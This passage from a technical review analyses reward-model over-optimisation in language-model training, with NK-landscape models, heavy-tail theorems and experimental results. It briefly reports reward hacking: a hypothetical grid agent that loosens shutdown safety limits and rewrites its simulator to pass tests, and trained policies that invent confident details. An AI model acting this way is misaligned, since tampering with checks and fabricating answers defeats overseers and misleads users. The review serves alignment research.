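
(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

which equals w when c is zero. It is negative only if c is below −a, so the errors must vary more than the truth and strongly oppose it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, for example, the fraction is −0.25. But such a proxy is negatively correlated with the truth from the outset, and a developer who compared it with human judgements would probably notice. Since the fraction is constant, the expected truth follows a straight line and cannot rise and then fall.

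The proxy can still rank the best candidates poorly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, calculated how quickly this happens with independent normal errors. If true value and error have equal variance, then by their formula the correlation between proxy and true value drops from 0.71 among all candidates to about 0.2 among the top millionth. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, because the true value keeps rising even as the correlation vanishes.

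The random start describes best-of-n sampling fairly well, because m is the reference policy's average quality and the search has no initial advantage over m to lose. It describes fine-tuning less well, because training can move the policy towards answers that the reference policy would almost never give. Independence is also doubtful for reward models, whose errors often favour particular features such as length. If the errors are more rugged than the truth, a proxy score far above its neighbours' is more likely to be a mistake, so w overstates how much of the gain is real.

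### A good start and a proxy that stops being informative

A wild-type protein and a trained language model are both much better than random strings. Suppose a search starts at a true fitness of 0.60 on a landscape with a mean of 0.50, and the proxy it climbs is unrelated to true fitness everywhere except the starting point. The search then changes sites at random with respect to true fitness.

If the search changes d sites, a contribution keeps its value only if none of the K + 1 sites it depends on is among them. With C(a, b) again the number of ways to choose b items from a, the probability is

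ρ(d) = C(N − K − 1, d) / C(N, d).

Every other contribution becomes a new random draw with mean m, so

expected truth = m + ρ(d) · (starting truth − m).

The derivation assumes that the starting point is unusual only in its own fitness. If it is also a local peak, all its neighbours are worse, so the initial fall is steeper.

The function ρ(d) is also the correlation between the fitness values of two strings that differ at d sites. Neidhart, Szendro and Krug (2013), in *Exact Results for Amplitude Spectra of Fitness Landscapes*, give this exact formula and point out that it does not depend on which sites interact. Campos and colleagues reasoned the same way but wrote N − K where N − K − 1 is correct. At K = N − 1, their formula gives a correlation of 1/N between neighbours, whose fitness values are actually unrelated.

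For N = 20 and d = 5, the correlation is 15/20, or 0.75, at K = 0 and 3,003/15,504, or 0.19, at K = 4. The expected truth is therefore 0.575 at K = 0 and 0.519 at K = 4. Other distances give:

| Sites changed | K = 0 | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.585 | 0.575 | 0.555 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.572 | 0.555 | 0.529 |
| 5 | 0.575 | 0.540 | 0.519 | 0.503 |
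| 10 | 0.550 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.500 |

Ruggedness does harm here because a good string is weaker evidence that nearby strings are good. Getting stuck doesn't contribute to the loss, and a local peak in the proxy would preserve some of the lead by ending the search early.

In the patent application *Method for optimal search on a technology landscape*, Kauffman, Lobo and MacReady (2001) draw a practical conclusion from the same property. They simulated firms looking for better production methods on NK-type landscapes and found that a firm with a poor or average method should try very different ones, whereas a firm with a good method should stay close to it. The simulated firms measure true efficiency and adopt only improvements, so a firm whose distant trial fails loses only what it spent on the search. A firm that relied on an uninformative proxy would adopt the worse method.

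The two calculations can be combined. Keep the equally rugged errors of the random-start case, but suppose that the start leads the mean by s and that the proxy happens to be exactly right there. The remainder then begins at (1 − w) · s and shrinks in proportion to ρ(d), which gives

change in expected truth = w · (gain in proxy) − (1 − w) · [1 − ρ(d)] · s.

With w = 1/2, s = 0.10 and five changes among 20 sites, the true value rises only if the proxy gains more than 0.025 at K = 0, or more than 0.081 at K = 4.

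This formula still doesn't explain why the true value should rise first. The lead disappears fastest at the beginning (at K = 4, the first change removes a quarter of it), so any loss should appear early. A rise followed by a fall is easier to explain if the proxy is more accurate near the start. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes this pattern in reward models, where high scores go with real quality early in training but the relationship breaks down on unfamiliar outputs.

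Suppose two well-chosen changes raise the true value from 0.60 to 0.66, after which the proxy carries no information about it. Five more changes lower the expected true value to about 0.62 at K = 0, which is still above the start, and to about 0.53 at K = 4.

For language models, assuming a good start is realistic, but assuming a completely uninformative proxy is too pessimistic, because a reward model probably keeps some accuracy on unfamiliar text. It is unclear what N and K would be for a written answer, so the formula describes a mechanism but cannot be used to predict the size of the effect. Reversion to the mean can erase the start's advantage but cannot take the expected true value below average, so a larger fall requires a proxy that tends to score bad strings higher than good ones.

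### Errors with heavy tails

Over-optimisation can also occur from a random start, with errors that are independent of quality, if very large errors are common enough. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reward model scores every answer correctly except one in 1,000, which receives a random bonus of up to a million points whatever its quality. Best-of-n then gives:

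| n | Chance that no sample has a bonus | Expected truth of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 1.52 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.00 |

With 100 samples, the chosen answer is usually the best one, but with 10,000 it is almost certainly the one with the largest bonus, whose quality is no better than average.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a proxy's error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value among options above a proxy threshold approaches the overall average as the threshold rises. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

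Their main theorem concerns the KL penalty. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy exceeds the target and stays within the limit. The proof moves a small amount of probability to answers with extreme scores. Suppose the reference policy gives scores above t with probability t^(−3), a power law, or e^(−t), an exponential tail, and a new policy gives such scores with probability 10/t:

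| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL with power-law tail (nats) | KL with exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

The average score rises by about 15 with the power law and about 10 with the exponential tail, whatever the threshold. As the threshold rises, the KL divergence shrinks towards zero with the power law, but raising the average by 10 with the exponential tail always requires at least 7.6 nats.

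The low-KL policy answers almost exactly as the reference policy does, except in a tiny share of extreme cases. If true quality is light-tailed, those few cases cannot raise its average by much. The policy can therefore get unlimited proxy reward with no more true value than the reference policy had, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to increase both reward and KL, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a fixed level. Once the reward is enormous, a policy gains more by making its extreme answers more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

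They conclude that the optimal policy can reach any level of true value as the penalty weakens, provided that the truth is unbounded and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp(proxy/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This weight equals exp(truth/β) · exp(error/β), and if the truth and the error are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of true values under the policy. The argument requires tails thinner than every exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. With exponentially distributed errors, the second factor has an infinite average once β is small enough, so no optimal policy exists.

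El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine this borderline case for a search that keeps the options with the highest proxy scores. If true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponential with a mean of 0.2, then by their formula the expected true quality is 0.81 for every proxy-score threshold above 1. Raising the threshold further has no effect on expected true quality, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. They also derive a strong form, in which further selection lowers expected true quality, for power-law errors with a thicker tail than that of true quality.

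### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

The available measurements suggest that the errors usually aren't heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts from a chat model, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to interpret but also consistent with a light tail. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, though they don't prove it.

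Random sampling reveals little about the rarest texts, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never produce it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of reward, with a KL divergence from the chat model of 13.35 nats. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could pick from about 1.7 million samples. They could not search every possible text, so a better search might still find extreme scores.

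Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree that common open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. To test the theory, they made the tails heavy by raising each score's absolute value to a power between 6 and 10 and keeping its sign. In training with a KL penalty, the altered proxy score kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

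Raising scores to a power doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would choose the same answers with or without it. The collapse therefore cannot come from new ranking mistakes. It probably comes from how reinforcement learning weights extreme scores, and perhaps also from larger scores outweighing a fixed penalty.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. The order-2 version is the logarithm of the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all answers. For the three power-law policies in the table above, it is 11.5, 16.1 and 20.7 nats, so it rises as the policies become more extreme instead of vanishing. They prove that a cap on this divergence limits the proxy's gain for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, but this does not guarantee that the true value rises with the proxy. In their experiments, higher-order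 versions also kept the proxy and the stronger model's score closer together.

### Errors that depend on quality

If reward models are light-tailed, and light-tailed independent errors are harmless, heavy tails cannot explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because errors depend on quality. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

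They illustrate the problem with errors that are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. True quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact when quality is below −1 or above 1, but in between it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre answer with a large positive error than from an excellent answer.

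In this example, the expected true value is about 0.56 among answers with proxy scores above 0. It rises to 0.74 for scores above 1, then falls to 0.57 for scores above 2 and 0.34 for scores above 3. As the threshold increases further, the expected true value eventually approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because extreme selection still favours the better answers within the noisy range. Their point still holds, since the expected true value never gets far above 1 however strict the selection is, and stricter selection lowers it over much of the realistic range.

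Majka and El-Mhamdi found a worse case, in which the error tends to be larger when the true value is smaller. In their example, the true value cannot be negative and the error has a power-law tail. As the proxy threshold m rises, the expected true value falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b − 1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold divides the expected true value by four. Thinner tails make it fall faster here, so tail thickness alone does not determine how dangerous a proxy is.

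Dependence seems the most plausible of these explanations for reward models. A reward model learns from a limited range of answers, and the features it overrates, such as length or a confident tone, can make an answer worse when a policy exaggerates them. The errors then grow as the answer gets worse, as in the three-site example.

### Highly capable optimisers

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain to be safe for an extremely capable optimiser to pursue. They study objectives that score outcomes without regard to the actions that produced them. Their optimiser knows its environment and always picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

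Marklund and colleagues compare this optimiser with two baselines. The first is a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the goal, which leaves things roughly as they are. For instance, an AI system that manages an electricity grid but acts at random would be very unlikely to get a software change approved. The second is a capable optimiser of an unrelated reward, which does much worse because it rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels.

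Their theorem says that to stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) · [v · log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about the true reward. Here v is the threshold and u is slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated reward. The number p is an upper limit on the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. With v = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits, because it must identify good outcomes for a million different situations. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers in practice, with terabytes for a single outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

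For comparison, each ranking of up to nine answers in InstructGPT's training data contains at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings for 33,000 prompts contain at most about 600,000 bits. But the labels are only part of a reward model's information, because it starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal about human preferences from ordinary text.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, which in NK terms is the fully random landscape, K = N − 1. The catastrophe is then an extreme case of reversion to the mean. The present state of the world is good, nearly all other outcomes are worth close to nothing, and an optimiser with too little information ends up at one of them. At low K, an optimiser needs far less information to avoid this, because a few small tables determine the value of every string.

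Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups with identical rewards. They argue that the requirement remains enormous if similar outcomes are also attainable in the same circumstances, because a group is then no easier to reach than a single outcome. Their argument still treats separate groups as unrelated. Reward models are useful because judgements about some prompts carry over to others, although the protein experiments show that this can fail far from the training data.

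A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that limited optimisation can be beneficial. The agent maximises λ times the proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies. This is the usual fine-tuning objective with λ in place of 1/β. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero make the agent do better than the uninformed policies, provided that those policies are not always equally good in practice. If all policies look equally good in advance, both theorems can apply to the same proxy. The true value then rises above the starting level under mild optimisation and falls below the safety threshold under unlimited optimisation.

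Goldilocks' Law does not imply that every proxy has a beneficial level of optimisation, and it gives no method for finding one. The information requirement also varies between uses of a reward model. A chatbot facing one known prompt can produce any answer, so p is 1 and the example above requires only 4 bits. The requirement grows with the variety of situations and with the agent's power to change them. Marklund and colleagues describe a grid-management agent that is rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then rewrites the simulator so that it still passes. A designer could forbid either trick after noticing it, but could not list every such trick in advance. The theorem also assumes a fixed objective, whereas a designer who keeps correcting the reward while the agent works does not have to supply all the information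 at the start.

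## Measuring over-optimisation against a fixed reward model

Finding the point where a language model's true performance starts to fall takes many human judgements, because the effects are small and each level of search effort needs its own comparisons. To avoid collecting so many, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judges.

### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as their gold reward model, which defines true performance in the experiment. A GPT-3 policy, with 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and they always labelled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of 100,000 such comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the policy against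 a proxy and recorded the gold score, which did not influence the search. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

These labels contain no mistakes or disagreements, so the proxy's errors must come from its limited size, limited training data, or the unfamiliar text that a search leads to.

Gao and colleagues used best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 samples, and reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update. Their main reinforcement learning runs had no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Under both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

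### How far best-of-n moves the policy

The shortcut formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n follows from ranks. Let u be the share of the reference policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n · u^(n − 1), because the other n − 1 answers must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density under the new policy:

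KL = ln(n) + (n − 1) · average of ln(u).

For the highest of n random ranks, ln(u) averages −1/n, so

KL = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n.

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. With ties, the formula is only the upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a similar rule for a system that keeps sampling until an answer falls into a chosen set. The KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the set's probability. Accepting only answers from the top 1% gives a divergence of 4.6 nats, compared with 3.6 for best-of-100. Best-of-100 has a lower divergence because it returns an answer from outside the top 1% about 37% of the time.

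### Two formulas for the rise and fall

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Taking the square root of KL makes d behave more like a distance, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change in the policy. The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β describes the loss that builds up with distance.

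Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trial and error, not from a theory. They settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000, then used it to successfully predict the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β).

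For reinforcement learning,

α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = βd = β · exp(α/β − 1).

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum best-of-n score, but that is the peak's position and not its height.)

Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, round numbers chosen for illustration. The peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
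| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow when counted in samples. By this formula, the whole gain disappears at d = 4, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt.

For reinforcement learning, take α = 0.45 and β = 0.15. The gold score peaks at 1.11 when d = e², or about 7.4, which is a KL of 55 nats, and returns to zero at 403 nats. The two examples deliberately differ widely in KL because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n only picks among the reference policy's own answers, whereas each reinforcement learning update starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates.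 When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to extremal Goodhart, which here means the reward model's failure on unfamiliar text. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter doubted that the effects can be separated so neatly. Leo Gao, writing as leogao, agreed that the division is blurry except for the simplest kind of independent noise.

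### Reward-model size, policy size and the KL penalty

With a larger proxy reward model, search can go further before true performance starts to fall. In both formulas, β falls smoothly as the reward model grows, roughly in line with the logarithm of its parameter count, while α in the reinforcement learning formula hardly changes. Small changes in β matter a lot because β appears inside an exponential. In the example above, lowering β from 0.15 to 0.12 moves the peak from 55 to 245 nats and raises its height from 1.11 to 1.88. More training comparisons also help. Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for their effect, but Aouad and colleagues later addressed this gap.

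The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. With only two sizes tested, this is at best suggestive evidence that policy size has little effect on over-optimisation.

The KL penalty did not help either. At any given KL, runs with a stronger penalty reached higher proxy scores but the same gold scores. The penalty therefore only made a run settle at a lower KL, and stopping an unpenalised run there would have given the same gold score. The penalised and early-stopped policies must still differ in some way that affects the proxy score but not the gold score. leogao guessed that penalised runs need many more updates to reach the same KL and that the extra updates exploit the proxy further. Gao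 and colleagues warn that the result may depend on training settings.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with open models. In some runs they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, which is about how often human labellers disagree. With these noisy labels and a single reward model, a penalty of 0.2 eliminated the fall in gold score but made the final score considerably lower. We would expect this if the penalty works like early stopping, because a strong penalty would halt the policy before its gold score peaks.

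### What stopping early saves

The formulas also give the price of stopping in the wrong place. Let x be the distance d divided by its value at the peak. The share of the maximum gain that remains is x(2 − x) for best-of-n and x(1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning:

| Distance relative to the peak | KL relative to the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
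| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | worse than the start | 0% |

Stopping at half the distance at which the gold score peaks loses at most a quarter of the gain, while going to twice that distance loses at least 39%. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early, which also saves computation. In the best-of-n example, 6 samples give about the same gold score as 22,000.

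The proxy score does not show where the peak is, so a developer has to compare a few saved versions on a better measure, such as human judgement, or predict the peak from earlier runs. Prediction seems feasible within one method and set of models, because the coefficients vary smoothly.

### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It raises the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's for each preferred answer, relative to the same ratio for the rejected one. The policy's implicit reward is β · ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], where β is again the strength of the penalty. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, so no network scores new text and the policy has no separate score to exploit.

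In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained open models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. To measure true performance, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, the models' win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. Many of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. This happened during the first pass through the data, so repeated training on the same examples cannot be the cause.

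The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so the models were not just writing ever longer summaries.

Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the shape of Gao's best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The data therefore support a curve that rises and then falls, but don't favour either of Gao's formulas.

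Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two judgements, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, then giving each 50% is optimal, but so is giving each 1% and the remaining 98% to C, which nobody has judged. Real prompts have far more unjudged answers. In a small simulated example with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

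### Gold reward that levels off

Longer training does not always bring a fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, built policies and proxy reward models from three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and OLMo), each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. Their gold reward is the average of two reward models with 8 billion parameters. They call proxy reward that the gold reward does not back "rent", after the economists' word for income that a firm wins from a regulator without creating value. Their capture index is the share of the proxy's gain that consists of rent:

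1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward).

An index of 0 means the whole gain is real, 1 means none of it is, and only a value above 1 means the policy is worse than at the start.

The best-of-n experiments used all three model families, and the reinforcement learning experiments used Qwen and Llama. After 600 reinforcement learning updates with a KL penalty, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66, so 41% to 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. The gold reward had stopped rising but had hardly fallen. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, it peaked at update 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept climbing. The policy was not stuck on a peak of the proxy, because then both scores would have stayed flat.

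The average gold reward hides some large changes. Wang and colleagues asked the policies 300 factual questions, and about 300 questions on studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist:

| Policy and proxy | Capture index | Correct answers | Questions left unanswered | Invented details about non-existent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, Qwen proxy | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
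| Qwen, Llama proxy | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, Qwen proxy | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, Llama proxy | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gives higher scores to confident details, whether or not they are true, and policies trained on it invent such details almost every time. The Llama proxy gives higher scores to answers that appear diligent, and policies trained on it typically explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. This made invented details less common, but the Llama policy's share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%. The policy was badly over-optimised on factual questions, even though its average reward on ordinary prompts had levelled off rather than fallen.

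Both proxies also failed to penalise sycophancy. They gave about the same score whether or not an answer adopted a user's mistaken suggestion, although the gold reward was much lower when it did. During training, the policies moved towards what the proxies rewarded, but sycophancy, which earned no extra reward, stayed as common as before.

### What audits change

Wang and colleagues then let the gold reward into training for a random fraction p of the answers. An audited answer receives its gold reward instead of its proxy reward, minus a fine of F times any rent above a tolerance. They kept p · F at 1 and varied how often audits happened. Two AI judges from an unrelated family compared the final policies' answers with those of the starting policy:

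| Audits | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| none | 66.6% |
| 2% of answers, F = 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% of answers, no fine | 68.0% |
| 20% of answers, F = 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, by about four percentage points for each tenfold increase in p. The rare audits halved the capture index, from 0.41 to 0.20, but had almost no effect on the judges' verdicts. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise, because an occasional huge fine dominates the update in which it occurs.

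The incentives are not quite equal either. If the gold reward stays the same, each extra unit of rent above the tolerance adds 1 − p to an answer's expected reward and subtracts p · F = 1 in expected fines. The net effect is −p, so the net penalty per unit of rent is ten times as large with audits of 20% as with audits of 2%. Wang and colleagues conclude from the condition without fines that deterrence matters more than the extra gold reward in training. But in that condition rent still adds 95% of its full value to the expected reward, so the result gives little evidence about what happens once fines have nearly cancelled the benefit.

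Auditing the answers on which two proxies disagreed most gave the highest score, 73.1%. Its lead over random audits of 5% of answers was within the margin of error, and it audited about 8% of answers instead of the planned 5%. The policy also showed a slight sign of producing extra answers just below the audit threshold.

In all of these runs, the search stops using a fixed proxy. Audits help because the search sometimes measures something closer to true performance.

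### When the curve falls and when it flattens

Wang and colleagues attribute their plateau to the KL penalty, which limits how far a policy can drift from the reference policy, but their evidence is weak. An exploratory run with a penalty of 0.001 lost 0.067 standard deviations of gold reward after its peak, while runs with penalties of 0.01 and 0.05 lost at most 0.007. However, losses across the experiment ranged from 0.00 to 0.10, so 0.067 does not stand out. The policies also ended between 112 and 261 nats from the reference policy, so the penalty did not limit drift tightly.

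Proxy quality is another possible reason. Gao and colleagues used proxies as small as 3 million parameters against a gold model of 6 billion, while Wang's proxies were only about five to eight times smaller than the gold models. If larger proxies delay the peak, Wang's policies may not have gone far enough past it to decline.

Some experiments stop too early to show a fall. Wang and colleagues found none in best-of-n with up to 256 samples, or about 4.5 nats. In the worked example, the gold score peaks at 147 samples and would have dropped only from 1.000 to 0.996 by 256 samples.

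Noise can also make a plateau look like a decline. The highest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true value, so later ones look worse. In simulations by Wang and colleagues with no true decline, the difference between the highest score and the final level averaged 0.09 standard deviations. They smoothed the curve before measuring this difference, which reduced the false decline to 0.02.

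Both patterns can occur within a single study. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a language model to judge each pair of new stories. Some judges gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, had been trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories. When the policy and its reasoning judge each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's gold Elo rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by update 460. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model would prefer the peak version's story to the final version's in about 85% of comparisons. Measurement noise is unlikely to explain a drop of that size. Across eight matched settings, however, the average drop after the peak was 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with verdict-only judges. Some of the 60-point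 drop is probably due to noise, because the peak is the highest of about 47 noisy ratings.

Policy size mattered more in Raychev and colleagues' experiments than in Gao and colleagues'. With reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around update 130, the 4-billion-parameter policy around update 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training. However, Raychev and colleagues counted updates, whereas Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL. In a test with a verdict-only judge, weakening the penalty raised the peak gold rating from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. Those policies still had room to improve, so a developer who had tightened the penalty as a precaution would have lost most of the gain.

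As with the protein networks, a proxy's accuracy on a fixed test set does not reliably predict how true performance will change as optimisation against the proxy increases. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal test loss are equally robust. But the Qwen and Llama proxies in Wang's reinforcement learning runs were both 79.8% accurate and led to opposite behaviour on questions without an answer. Raychev and colleagues found that a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

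### The gold model is also a proxy

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the gold model is itself an imperfect imitation of human judgement. A riddle in Gao and colleagues' appendix makes the point: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned the right answer, a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned an explanation of potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. By the gold standard the search had improved the answer. (The gold scores on this question also jump up and down as n grows, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.)

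The basic finding holds despite the objection. A gold model is a fixed function that the experimenter can evaluate exactly, and the proxies learned from labels that follow it without error. Search on such a proxy can still lower the gold score, so over-optimisation can occur even when labellers are consistent and there is no confusion about what people want.

Using a gold model in place of human judgment is a more serious problem for measuring the size of the effect and the position of the peak. Experiments with a gold model leave out the gap between labels and human intent, which leogao thinks may contain most of the difficulty. Gold and proxy models also tend to share architectures and training text, so they may make the same mistakes. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so the experiment shows an improvement where a person would see none. The gold model may also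 be unreliable on the strange text that a long search produces, and may give low scores to answers that people would like.

Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against judges from two other model families, which agreed with it on 85% to 87% of the pairs on which they gave a verdict. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one family, but all the judges are language models and could share a bias.

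A similar check by Raychev and colleagues was less reassuring. Their gold model rated the best policies trained with verdict-only judges above those trained with reasoning judges by 135 Elo points in one setting and 269 in another, which implies winning about 69% and 82% of direct comparisons. A larger judge from the same model family, given different instructions, compared 40 pairs of stories in each setting. It chose the verdict-only policy's story in 17 pairs (43%) in the first setting and 25 (63%) in the second. In the first setting, 94% of the verdict-only policy's stories began with the same line.

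## How much search a reward model can bear: preference data, ensembles and pessimism

Gao and colleagues had no rule for how improvement depends on the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derive one from a simple theoretical model, in which the best possible improvement grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons.

### A ceiling set by the data

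In this model, each answer in a large pool has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p, and the policy must choose a relevant one. The developer has M comparisons between pairs of answers, with the pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The reference policy also chooses answers independently of their rewards, so its average true reward is μ. A policy that uses the comparisons can do better, but its KL divergence from the reference policy must be at most D nats. Its gain is its average true reward minus μ.

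The KL limit gives one ceiling. For any function f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Take f = t · (reward − μ), where t is any positive number. Under the reference policy the reward is normal, so e^f averages exp(t²σ²/2). Therefore t · gain ≤ D + t²σ²/2, or

gain ≤ D/t + tσ²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2D)/σ, where it equals σ√(2D).

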